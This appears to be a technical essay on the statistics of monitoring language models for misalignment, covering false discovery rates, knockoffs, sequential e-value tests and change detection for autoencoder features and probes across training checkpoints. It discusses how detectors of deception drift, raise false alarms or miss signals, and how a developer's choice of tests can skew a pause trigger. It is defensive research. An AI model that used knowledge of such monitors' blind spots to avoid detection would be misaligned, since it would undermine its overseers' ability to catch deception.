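Here π₀ is the proportion of null hypotheses that are true, *f*₀ is the distribution of scores when the null hypothesis holds, and *f* is the distribution of all scores. In the example with 100 real shifts of 4, a feature that scores exactly 3.5 just makes it onto a list with an FDR of 10%, but its own chance of being a false discovery is 45%. For a feature that scores 5, the chance is 0.2%.

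With 32,768 scores, the developer can estimate *f* fairly well where scores are common. The estimate is least reliable in the far tail, which matters most here, and any error in the reference distribution *f*₀ also causes an error in the local rate. Local rates are useful for deciding which features to examine first.

### Harmless changes lower the bar

If every null hypothesis is true, any flag is false. The share of false flags is then 1 when the procedure flags anything and 0 when it doesn't, so the FDR equals the family-wise error rate. A developer who promised to pause at any flag, and used a 10% FDR, would have at most a 10% chance of a false trigger at a checkpoint where nothing had changed. (Over 40 such checkpoints, if independent, the chance would be 98.5%. Controlling the FDR over a continuing stream of tests takes other methods, some of which replace p-values with e-values, another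 measure of evidence.)

This protection disappears once some features have really changed. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that the FDR allows more errors when the procedure rejects many hypotheses and fewer when it rejects few. A list of 100 flags at 10% can contain about ten false ones on average. Any real change counts as a true discovery under the FDR, including a change in how the model formats code.

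The table assumes independent features, a 10% FDR, and harmless changes large enough for the procedure to flag them every time.

| Harmless real changes among 32,768 features | Average number of false flags | Chance of at least one false flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 10% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 67% |
| 50 | 5.7 | 99.4% |
| 90 | 10.1 | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 107 | Nearly 100% |

Harmless changes are normal, since training is meant to change the model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning (2026)* trained a small Gemma model separately on four tasks and used a fixed autoencoder to identify which features each task disrupted. Even two sound runs of the same process differ. In the earlier example, ordinary variation between sound runs gave the z-scores a standard deviation of 2.45 instead of 1. At 10%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would set a z-score threshold of about 2.05 and flag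 about 6,600 features in that sound model.

Those 6,600 flags would set off an any-flag trigger, and so would the flags left under the stricter Bonferroni correction, because the differences are real. A developer might therefore screen all the features but pause only for flags on those that relate to misalignment. Harmless changes in other features would then make false flags on these features more likely. Suppose 200 of the 32,768 features relate to deception, and none of them has changed. If no other feature has changed either, the chance that the procedure flags any of the 200 is below 0.1%. If 1,000 other features have changed harmlessly, for example because the model learned to write better code, the threshold falls from about 4.5 to 2.7 and the chance rises to about 49%, even though the evidence about deception is the same.

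The developer can avoid this by running the procedure on the 200 features alone. If none of them has changed, the chance that any is flagged is at most 10%, whatever happens to the other 32,568. A company can also manipulate the result through its choice of tests. It can make a trigger based on the family-wise error rate harder to set off by adding irrelevant tests, and it can make every other feature in an FDR screen easier to flag by adding tests that are certain to be flagged.

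Reviewing the list can also concentrate the false positives. Suppose a list of 100 flags contains 89 real but harmless changes, ten chance results and one sign of real deception. The reviewers find ordinary explanations for the 89 and set them aside. Ten of the remaining 11 flags are false, so the share of errors has risen from 10% to 91%. Chance results are the most likely to lack an explanation, and a worried reviewer will take an unexplained flag most seriously when the feature has a sinister label. An FDR guarantee for a whole list doesn't extend to a subset selected afterwards.

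### Knockoffs

The tests so far examine each feature separately. If one feature responds to lies and another responds to apologies, which often accompany lies, both will differ between honest and dishonest answers, though a developer may want only the first. Candès and colleagues therefore define a null feature as one that adds no information about the label once we know all the other features.

Their method, model-X knockoffs, gives every feature a synthetic copy, or knockoff, to compete against. The copies have to meet two conditions. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged, and the knockoffs must carry no information about the label beyond what the real features carry. The second condition is easy to meet by generating them without looking at the labels. The method then works as follows:

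1. Fit a model that predicts the label from all the features and all the knockoffs together.
2. For each feature, subtract the size of its knockoff's coefficient from the size of its own. Call the result *W*.
3. Find the smallest *t* for which (1 + number of features with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number with *W* ≥ *t*) is at most *q*.
4. Flag every feature with *W* ≥ *t*.

A null feature is interchangeable with its knockoff, so it is as likely to lose by a given margin as to win by it. The number of features that lose by at least *t* is therefore a conservative estimate of the number of null features that win by at least *t*. The method needs no p-values and allows any dependence between features, but the researcher must know the joint distribution of all the features to generate valid knockoffs.

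Because of the 1 in the third step, the ratio can't fall to 10% unless at least ten features win by *t* or more. At a 10% FDR, the method therefore flags either no features or at least ten. This matters for a trigger because the method can never flag one deception feature by itself, however strong the signal.

### 129 features for sentiment

Enkhbayar applied knockoffs to autoencoder features from one layer of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. Estimating how the features vary together requires more sentences than features, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 of 32,768 features with the highest average activation. At a target FDR of 10%, the method selected 129 of the 512. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the highly active features carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations.

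Dropping 98.4% of the features before testing doesn't raise the false discovery rate, because the filter ignores the sentiment labels. But the study has no results for the 32,256 dropped features, a limitation Enkhbayar partly acknowledges by warning that the filter may miss rare but important ones. The third-strongest feature was active on only 5% of the sentences and passed the filter because its activations were large enough to keep its average high. A feature for deliberate deception could easily be rarer than that.

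Filtering out rare features can still help, because a flag on one may be hard to reproduce with a second autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features (2025)* compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point. The features that fired most often tended to appear in all of them, while the rarest tended to appear in just one.

The larger doubt concerns the knockoffs, which Enkhbayar generated as if the features were jointly normal, while writing that the guarantee does not require normality. A sparse feature might be exactly zero on 95% of sentences and positive on the rest. Its knockoff is never exactly zero and is sometimes negative, so the two are easy to tell apart and the swapping condition fails.

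How much this matters depends on the data. Gimenez, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Knockoffs for the Mass*, simulated 30 features from a mixture of three bell curves, and ten of the features affected the label. At a target FDR of 20%, the actual FDR was 18% with knockoffs from the correct mixture and 56% with knockoffs from a single bell curve. The single curve missed most of the correlation between features, so null features that were correlated with real ones had knockoffs that were much less correlated with them, and the method selected those null features. Gimenez and colleagues measured importance with logistic regression coefficients, much as Enkhbayar did.

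Fan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs*, give reasons for more optimism. They used bell-curve knockoffs to find mutations that make HIV resistant to drugs. Mutation data are categorical and far from a bell curve, yet the FDR stayed near the 20% target in almost all cases. They also proved that such knockoffs control the FDR as samples grow, for importance scores that use only the features' averages, variances and correlations. Enkhbayar's penalised logistic regression isn't such a score, so the proof doesn't cover it. *Rejoinder (2019)*, a reply by researchers who developed knockoffs for genetics, describes the method as typically quite robust but notes that a wrong distribution can inflate errors. Enkhbayar reports no test of the actual error rate, so the 10% is a target rather than a demonstrated rate. Such a test could invent labels that depend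 on a few chosen features and count the wrong selections.

Even if the knockoffs were valid, the conclusion about noise would not follow, because FDR control limits false selections but doesn't limit how many real features a method misses. Enkhbayar's results suggest that the method missed some. Of the 512 features, 332 had a positive *W* and 180 didn't. A null feature is about as likely to have a negative *W* as a positive one, so no more than about 180 of the 332 should be null. That leaves at least 150 or so with some real signal, more than the 129 selected.

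A feature can also be informative and still be null in the technical sense. If two features are perfect copies, neither adds anything once the other is known, so both are null even if they detect sentiment perfectly. In the earlier example with groups of eight copies, a perfect deception detector would be null, and so would its seven copies. Real features are rarely perfect copies, but strong similarity still makes them hard to select.

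Enkhbayar also describes features with a strongly negative *W* as misleading. Candès and colleagues prove that the signs for null features behave like independent coin flips, so some features unrelated to sentiment should have large negative values. The suggested report, that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", overstates the result, because the 10% limit applies to the average over repeated experiments and not to any single list. The study used a single random seed, and different random knockoffs would have given a somewhat different list.

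A correctly selected feature may not affect what the model does. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to select features for 11 tasks. In one example, which they chose afterwards as an illustration, a Gemma model completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. A reviewer therefore can't assume that the top-ranked features affect the model's behaviour most.

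### A list or a trigger

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure over all 32,768 features is a good default for choosing what to investigate. In the example with 100 real shifts, it finds 44 more real changes than Bonferroni does, and reviewers examine about eight false positives. The developer can choose *q* according to the staff time available. If most of the real changes turn out to be harmless, a reference that allows for ordinary variation between sound runs will help much more than lowering *q*.

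When a commitment requires a pause after any single flag, the family-wise error rate is still the right one to control. Benjamini and Hochberg themselves recommend controlling it when a single wrong result is likely to make the overall conclusion wrong.

The FDR can support a binding trigger if the developer acts on the list of flagged features as a whole. A list with only false positives has an error share of 1, so a procedure with a 5% FDR can produce one at most 5% of the time. Similarly, it can produce a list that is at least half false at most 10% of the time. A developer could therefore promise to pause if the procedure flags, say, 20 of the 200 deception features, because a few errors among the 20 wouldn't change the conclusion. Correlated features could still produce 20 false flags together, so the developer should rerun the whole procedure on shuffled labels to see how often that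 happens. The developer must also count every flag towards the 20, because the guarantee no longer holds if reviewers first remove the ones they can explain.

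## Testing again at every training checkpoint

A threshold that suits one checkpoint is too low for a whole training run, because every checkpoint adds another chance of a false alarm. Developers such as OpenAI already track misalignment flags from one training step to the next. How much higher the threshold must be depends on whether each checkpoint is tested on new data, the same data, or the earlier data plus new data.

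### New data and accumulating data

Suppose the developer tests a single probe at the 5% level at each checkpoint, using only prompts newly drawn for that checkpoint. If the probe has nothing to detect, the 40 tests are independent and the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%.

Medical researchers who check a clinical trial before it ends have a milder problem, because each look includes all the data from earlier looks, so successive results usually agree. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, calculated how often an ordinary two-sided 5% test would give at least one false positive if researchers ran it at every look. With equally spaced looks, the rate is 14.2% after five looks, 19.3% after ten and about 30% after 40. It keeps rising with more looks, and a researcher who never stopped looking would be certain to get a false positive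 eventually.

The hypothetical developer runs the same 500 prompts at every checkpoint and scores each checkpoint separately, which fits neither case exactly. If the model hardly changes, the 40 scores are nearly copies of one score, and the chance of any false alarm stays close to 5%. The more the activations change, the closer that chance gets to 87%. Reusing prompts therefore makes a false alarm less likely, but one that does occur tends to last for more checkpoints.

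The developer could instead draw new prompts each time and pool all the scores so far, as in a clinical trial. But a treatment usually has much the same effect throughout a trial, whereas a model can become misaligned partway through training. Suppose a probe has no signal until checkpoint 31, when its z-score starts to average 4. The pooled z-score averages 0.7 at that checkpoint, 3.4 at checkpoint 35 and 6.3 at checkpoint 40. A test of checkpoint 31's scores alone would probably have caught the change.

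### Spending the error rate over time

Trial statisticians handle repeated looks at the data with alpha spending, which Lan and DeMets (1983) introduced in *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials*. Researchers decide in advance how much of the total error rate α they may use by each point in the trial. At each look, they set the threshold so that the chance of a first false positive there equals the α that has become available since the previous look.

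The main choice, shown by two older designs, is whether to use the same threshold at every look (Pocock) or start with a very high one and lower it (O'Brien and Fleming). The table gives both boundaries for five equally spaced looks at accumulating data, with a total two-sided error rate of 5%.

| Look | Pocock threshold (z) | p-value needed | O'Brien–Fleming threshold (z) | p-value needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
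| 1 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.63 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.04 | 0.041 |

A single planned test would need a z-score of 1.96. O'Brien and Fleming's final threshold is barely higher, so the early looks reduce the final test's power very little, but only an enormous effect can stop the trial at the first look. Many trials use this design because early results come from few patients. The developer has 500 prompts at the first checkpoint as well as the last, so very high early thresholds would mostly discard good evidence. An even split is the better default for a training run.

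These thresholds also assume a known correlation between looks, which accumulating data have and a changing model doesn't. Without it, the developer can divide 5% into 40 parts of 0.125%, which is valid however the checkpoints are related. If nobody knows how many checkpoints there will be, checkpoint *k* can get

0.05 × 6/(π²*k*²)

because these amounts add up to 5% over an endless series. The first checkpoint gets 3%, but the tenth gets only 0.03% and the fortieth 0.0019%.

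Shuffling can recover some of the power that an even split loses. If the developer runs the same 500 audit and 500 benign prompts at every checkpoint, it can apply each shuffle of the labels to all checkpoints so far, which gives a complete history of chance results. At each checkpoint, the developer sets the threshold so that the share of shuffled histories with an alarm equals the error rate allotted so far. This extends Westfall and Young's method from features to checkpoints. It requires storing about 1.3 billion scores by the end of the run, which is manageable.

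### Evidence that the developer can read at any time

E-values allow more freedom than alpha spending, which requires a plan for when to look at the results. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) defines an e-value as a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. Large e-values are evidence against that hypothesis. If it is true, the probability that an e-value reaches 1/α is at most α, by Markov's inequality. An e-process is a sequence whose current value is an e-value whenever the researcher stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the results so far.

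One way to build an e-process is to multiply likelihood ratios, each of which compares how probable a score is under some alternative and under the null hypothesis. Suppose a probe's z-score has mean 0 if there is no signal and mean δ if there is one, with a standard deviation of 1 either way. The likelihood ratio for a score *z* is then

*e* = exp(δ*z* − δ²/2)

Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, describe this kind of procedure as a series of bets. The bettor starts with one unit of money and stakes all of it each time, and each result multiplies the stake by *e*. If the null hypothesis holds, no bet is profitable on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the money *M* ever reaches 1/α:

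P(*M*ₜ ≥ 1/α at some time *t*) ≤ α

For a 5% error rate, the alarm level is 20. The following example uses δ = 1 and new prompts at each checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | z-score | Likelihood ratio | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.23 | 2.01 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 4.06 | 4.06 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.49 | 6.05 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 3.67 | 22.2 |

The alarm goes off at checkpoint 6, although no single score would pass a test that splits the 5% false-alarm rate evenly over 40 checkpoints. The highest score, 1.9, has a p-value of 0.029, and that test requires 0.00125 or less. The developer could have continued testing to checkpoint 400 without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%.

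This freedom means the developer needs stronger evidence. Whatever δ the developer chooses, the product can't reach 20 until the pooled z-score is at least 2.45, whereas a single planned one-sided test needs only 1.64. With δ = 1, the product tends to shrink even when there is a real signal, if that signal shifts the scores by less than 0.5. Kurečka and colleagues avoid relying on one guess by averaging the money of many bettors with different strategies, since the average is still an e-process. The developer can also change δ, or even the prompts, in response to earlier results, provided that both are fixed before the next scores come in and the null hypothesis covers the new prompts.

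Multiplying e-values requires each new one to have an expected value of at most 1 given everything that came before. Reusing the same prompts breaks this rule. If the model didn't change at all, the same z-score would come up at all 40 checkpoints, and a score above about 0.57, which happens by chance 28% of the time, would eventually push the product past 20. A developer who wants to keep the same prompts can instead add the e-values, each weighted by 1/40. The running total can only rise, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is still at most 5%. But a single checkpoint would then need an e-value of 800 to set off the alarm by itself.

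E-values also depend on an accurate reference distribution. If the true standard deviation of the z-scores is 1.2 instead of the assumed 1, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 12.5%.

### Thousands of processes at once

The 32,768 features would each have their own e-process. To limit the chance of any false alarm to 5%, a Bonferroni-style rule raises the alarm level from 20 to

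32,768 / 0.05 = 655,360

With δ = 1 and a true shift of 1, the logarithm of the product grows by an average of 0.5 per checkpoint. A single probe would then take about six checkpoints to reach 20, and a feature about 27 to reach 655,360. An inaccurate reference causes more false alarms at this higher threshold. If the true standard deviation is 1.2, the limit on their expected number rises from 0.05 to about 3.

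The developer can also average the e-values. Expected values average in the same way whether or not the features are correlated, so the average is itself an e-value for the hypothesis that no feature has a signal. This global test is much simpler than Fisher's method or higher criticism because it needs neither independence nor shuffling. The developer can check the average at any time only if each feature's process stays valid given the past scores of all the features. If the average reaches 20, at least one feature probably has a signal. One feature with an e-value of 655,360 would be enough, and so would 100 features at 6,554 each. Like other global tests, the average doesn't identify which features have a signal.

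For a list of features, the e-BH procedure replaces the p-values in the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with e-values. The developer sorts the *m* e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th is at least

*m* / (*k* × *q*)

and flags the top *k*. At a false discovery rate of 10%, one feature alone would need an e-value of 327,680, while 100 features would need 3,277 each.

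*Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* credits Wang and Ramdas (2022) with proving that e-BH controls the FDR under any dependence between e-values. If the procedure flags *R* features, each false flag adds 1/*R* to the share of flags that are false. A flagged feature's e-value is at least *m*/(*Rq*), so 1/*R* is at most *q*/*m* times that e-value. Averaged over repetitions, each feature without a signal adds at most *q*/*m*, for a total of at most *q*. e-BH therefore doesn't need Benjamini and Yekutieli's correction for arbitrary dependence, which would have divided *q* by 10.97. The method also works at any stopping time if each feature has an e-process.

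### Six features out of 89

In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (listed for ICML 2026), Khera used e-BH to test whether each autoencoder feature was necessary for the model's behaviour. Khera built each feature's e-process from paired ablations, experiments that switch the feature off. A researcher can stop after any number of ablations.

The procedure made no false discoveries in ten runs on an artificial task with known answers, at a target of 5%. Khera then tested GPT-2 small, an early language model, on indirect object identification, which requires completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The procedure selected six of 89 candidate features, five of which already had published interpretations that fit the task. Each of the six must have had an e-value of at least 297 under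 the e-BH formula.

Model-X knockoffs with a bell-curve fit, which Enkhbayar used to select 129 features for sentiment, selected none of the 89. This is limited evidence against them, because at a 5% false discovery rate target the usual version of knockoffs can't select fewer than 20 features. If only about six features matter, it has to select none. Knockoffs also test whether a feature adds information about a label, whereas Khera tested whether removing a feature changes the model's output.

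Khera's question is arguably better for a misalignment trigger, because a feature can carry information about deception without affecting what the model does. But all of these ablations were on one finished model. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers similar tools for measuring how accurately an explanation predicts the effects of interventions, with confidence intervals that stay valid when researchers check the results as the experiment runs. In Asiaee's tests, a betting method reduced the resources needed for certification by a factor of 10 to 30 compared with a simpler method. Neither paper deals with a model that changes during the test.

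### Monitoring a single output

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies a sequential test to an AI agent while it works on a task. A second model, called a verifier, scores each of the agent's steps. The null hypothesis is that the agent will reach a correct answer. After each step, the method estimates how much more probable the scores so far would be if the agent were going to fail than if it were going to succeed.

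If they knew the two probabilities exactly, the ratio would be an e-process and 1/α would be a valid alarm level. But they train a classifier at each step to estimate the ratio, and estimation errors can break the guarantee. They therefore run the method on separate successful attempts, record the highest ratio in each, and set the threshold from those maxima. This is the same kind of threshold Gao uses for activation monitors, with a whole attempt as the alarm unit.

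The researchers tested three agents on six sets of mathematics problems and general questions. These are their results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, when they allowed a false-alarm rate of 40%:

| Method | False alarms | Failed attempts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score with a fixed cutoff | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a variant of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
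| Estimated ratio with a calibrated threshold (E-valuator) | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

A 40% false-alarm rate is far too high for a trigger that pauses training, but it may be acceptable when the aim is to save computation. On one set of mathematics problems, E-valuator kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) found in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* that a simpler design does about as well. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time a verifier's safety score falls below a fixed threshold. To set the threshold, they count the safe calibration outputs that a candidate threshold would flag, add one, and divide by the total number of safe calibration outputs plus one. They choose the highest threshold that keeps this fraction within the permitted false-alarm rate. They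 also tested a stricter version, in which the false-alarm limit holds for most calibration sets instead of only on average across them.

They compared both versions with E-valuator on mathematics problems, conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, and single harmful and harmless exchanges. E-valuator with a calibrated threshold caught the most cases in the conversations, while the simple monitors caught the most in the single exchanges. On one of the two models that solved mathematics problems, E-valuator with Ville's threshold exceeded its permitted false-alarm rate when that rate was 5% or 10%, the levels most relevant to a trigger.

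The simple monitors raised their correct alarms earlier, after about half of the output on the mathematics problems. But Schirmer and colleagues average the delay only over the cases that each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases late can look slower. Sadhuka and colleagues found the opposite order on the same set of problems, where E-valuator needed 5.5 steps on average and the alternatives needed at least 6.8, but the two teams used different agents and verifiers. The verifier seems to matter more than the statistics. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced their verifier with the model's own confidence in its words, the share of wrong answers caught at a 30% false-alarm rate fell from over 90% to about 50%.

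Both studies test within one output or one attempt at a task, and a developer can collect hundreds of those. When the tests are repeated across training checkpoints, the equivalent of one attempt is an entire training run. The split that Sadhuka and colleagues use for a 5% error rate requires at least 116 successful attempts. A developer that completes six sound training runs a year would need about 19 years to collect that many.

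### An endless stream of tests

A developer that trains models continuously never has the complete set of p-values that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure requires. Online false discovery rate (FDR) methods let the developer decide on each test as it arrives. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2018) describes one such method, LORD, in which the developer starts with an allowance of error rate, uses some of it on each test, and regains some with every discovery.

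Suppose the developer runs one test per checkpoint, aims for an FDR of 10%, and divides an initial budget of 5% across checkpoints in proportion to 1/*k*², as before. With no discoveries, the test at checkpoint 40 has a significance level of 0.0019%. In a widely used version of LORD, a first discovery at checkpoint 39 would raise that level to about 3%, or 1,600 times as high.

SAFFRON, a later method by Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues (2018), uses up its error budget only on tests with p-values above a cutoff such as 0.5, because smaller p-values may come from real signals. This gives it more power when real signals are common. The usual proofs for both methods assume independent p-values, but reusing prompts makes them dependent. *Online multiple testing with e-values* (Xu and Ramdas, 2024) gives a version that allows any dependence.

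Online false discovery rate (FDR) methods loosen the threshold for later tests after each discovery, even if the discovery is a harmless change, as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure also does. If a test detects a change in the model's coding features at checkpoint 39, the test for deception at checkpoint 40 becomes more lenient. Online FDR methods are therefore better suited to updating the developer's list of features to investigate than to triggering the commitment.

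### Detecting when a change begins

An e-process that starts at the first checkpoint may also be slow to detect a late change. With δ = 1, the logarithm of the product falls by an average of 0.5 at each checkpoint without a signal, so after 30 such checkpoints the product is typically below one millionth. If a shift of 1 then appears, the product takes about 36 more checkpoints to reach 20, but only ten remain in the run.

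Change detection methods solve this by resetting. In the best-known one, Page's CUSUM (1954), the developer sets the product back to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so a late signal has hardly any earlier losses to recover. But each reset starts a new attempt with a small chance of reaching the alarm level by luck. The attempts never end, so the detector is certain to give a false alarm eventually. The 5% limit from Ville's inequality applies only if the product is never reset.

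Engineers therefore describe such detectors by their average run length, the average time until a false alarm when nothing has changed. (Sadhuka and colleagues use the term differently, for the average number of steps before their method correctly stops a failing agent.) A CUSUM with an alarm level of *A* has an average run length of at least *A* checkpoints. With an alarm level of 20, the guaranteed average is only 20 checkpoints, or half a training run.

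To keep the chance of a false alarm in a 40-checkpoint run at or below 5%, the developer has to set the alarm level at 40/0.05, or 800. The average run length is then at least 800 checkpoints, or 20 training runs. After a shift of 1, the statistic takes about 13 checkpoints to reach 800, so the developer would still miss a shift that began at checkpoint 31. If the developer had chosen δ = 2, detecting a shift of 2 would take about three or four checkpoints.

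### When "no change" is false from the start

All of these methods limit false alarms when the null hypothesis holds. But training is meant to change the model, so the null hypothesis that a detector's average stays the same becomes false almost immediately. Kurečka and colleagues make a similar point about monitoring a system against a single model learned from data. That learned model is never exactly right, so the operator should expect an alarm and will learn very little from it.

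Sequential tests can make this worse because they accumulate evidence of small differences. If harmless training shifts a probe's z-score by 0.8, an e-process with δ = 1 will typically reach 20 after about ten checkpoints. The test correctly detects a shift, but the trigger is false because the shift is harmless.

Probes can also stop detecting the property they were trained to detect when the model changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four properties on two language models and then updated the models without changing the probes. Storing the model's numbers less precisely caused a large drop in AUROC (at least 0.05) in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning caused a large drop in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Across all updates, large drops were most common for privacy probes, at 57% of cases, compared with only 8% for refusal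 probes.

Probes also lose accuracy during reinforcement learning and continued training. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tracked a probe that reads which task the prompt assigns to which name. During reinforcement learning on code, the original probe's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4%. A probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 79.2%, so about half the loss came from using an old probe. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a much faster decline, with probe accuracy near chance after 1,500 further training steps.

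Other studies found that probes can transfer well. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes for a text's authorship worked almost as well when moved between base models and their post-trained versions, at least when they read activations from the text itself. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for probes that separate harmful from harmless prompts. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), one type of probe for benchmark performance kept an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.77 on later checkpoints, while another type fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

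Good transfer in this sense isn't enough for a trigger, because a probe can keep ranking prompts correctly while all its scores shift. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set the thresholds of harmful-prompt probes to flag 1% of benign prompts, then kept them fixed through 18 comparisons between versions of public models. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. In another comparison, the scores shifted down, and the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%.

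Eight of the ten increases came from a group of nine comparisons, most of them between a base model and its instruction-following version. Four later post-training stages changed the false-positive rate by less than a quarter. That is encouraging for a developer who monitors only the end of training, but Shire and Kim warn that the two groups also differed in how the models received their prompts. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned one model on either general instructions or safety data. After 25 steps of each, the false-positive rate in the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its target with general instructions and 21 times with one of the safety data sets. So safety training, which a developer would particularly want to monitor, can raise the false-positive rate much more than training on general instructions.

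### Re-fitting, rolling references and margins

The developer can respond to harmless drift in three ways, and each has its own blind spot.

| Approach | Null hypothesis | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Re-fit the probe or its threshold at each checkpoint | Audit prompts score no higher than benign prompts do now | A change that affects both kinds of prompt |
| Compare with the previous checkpoint | The average has not risen since then | A slow rise |
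| Allow a stated margin above a fixed reference | The average has risen by no more than the margin | A signal smaller than the margin |

Re-fitting works well against stale probes. Duan repaired every probe that needed it by matching the updated model's activations to the old ones, without new labels. Shire and Kim show that this kind of repair may preserve AUROC but still leave the false-positive rate wrong. Resetting the threshold on 1,000 benign prompts brought the rate back to within about 4% of its target in all nine main comparisons where they tried it. In the worst-hit model, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts at the corrected threshold, compared with 40% before the update.

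A threshold that is reset at every checkpoint is set to flag about 1% of benign prompts each time. If the model becomes deceptive in ordinary conversations as well as in the audit, both sets of scores rise and the threshold rises with them, so the audit can miss the change. The developer should therefore record every reset and investigate large ones. A re-fitted probe is also a new detector, so the developer has to test it on prompts that were not used to fit it.

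A rolling reference compares each checkpoint with the previous one, which removes most of the drift because neighbouring checkpoints are similar. However, it can miss a slow rise. If a feature rises by half a standard error at each of 40 checkpoints, and each checkpoint is tested on new prompts, the average z-score is only 0.35, even though the total rise is 20 standard errors. Comparing with the start of the run would reveal the rise, but it would also pick up the harmless drift.

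Testing for a change beyond a margin comes closest to the trigger's purpose. Kurečka and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that moves along a row of cells. Their null hypothesis allows a move to the right to succeed with any probability from 65% to 85%. A bet that multiplies the money by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure is fair under this hypothesis, because it multiplies the money by at most 0.995 on average. If wind raises the true probability to 95%, the money grows and typically reaches 20 after about 67 moves.

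*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) does something similar for language models. It gives the same prompts to a baseline model and a second model, scores their answers, and bets that the scores differ by more than a chosen tolerance. The test reads outputs, but the developer can apply the same principle to activations. For a margin of *b* standard errors, the likelihood ratio becomes

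*e* = exp(δ(*z* − *b*) − δ²/2)

and its expected value is at most 1 for any true shift up to *b*.

The margin has to be based on how much features vary between sound training runs. In the earlier example, a feature's average varies between such runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, measured in units of its spread across single prompts. If this variation follows a bell curve, a margin of 0.47 is wide enough for all 32,768 features in a sound model about 95% of the time. With this margin, a Bonferroni test at one checkpoint triggers only if a feature's average rises by at least 0.68 with 500 prompts, or 0.53 with 5,000. More prompts therefore let the test detect smaller rises beyond the margin, whereas they produced more false triggers in a test for any change at all.

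A margin this wide would hide most of the signals considered so far. A shift of 4 standard errors is only 0.18 on this scale, and the developer can't distinguish it from ordinary variation however many prompts it uses. With the same variation between runs, a margin of 0.28 and a threshold of about 0.41 would be enough for the 20 probes. This is another reason to base the pause on a few trusted probes and use the features mainly for investigation. The developer should set the margin before the run starts, because it would be easy to justify a wider one after a high score.

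## Searching for prompts that set off a detector

The tests so far assume that the developer either fixes the audit prompts in advance or draws them at random. But auditors looking for misbehavior often try a prompt, look at the result, and write the next prompt to push the detector's score higher. If a model misbehaves only in unusual circumstances, this usually finds the problem much faster than a fixed set of prompts.

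Searching for prompts also makes a high score harder to interpret. The average score over 500 random prompts estimates how the model behaves on prompts of that kind. In a search, the auditor keeps prompts because they scored high, so their average depends on the auditor's skill and patience as well as on the model.

### How many attempts did it take?

Suppose a sound model trips a detector on 1 prompt in 10,000. As with repeated tests, the chance of at least one hit grows with the number of prompts. A directed search also raises the chance of a hit on each attempt.

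| Search | Chance of a hit per attempt | Attempts | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 in 10,000 | 500 | 4.9% |
| Random | 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 | 99.3% |
| Directed, twice as effective | 1 in 5,000 | 500 | 9.5% |
| Directed, 20 times as effective | 1 in 500 | 500 | 63% |
| Directed, 200 times as effective | 1 in 50 | 500 | Nearly 100% |

OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. If even a crude clue like this can double the hit rate, an auditor who adapts each prompt to the last result can probably do much better.

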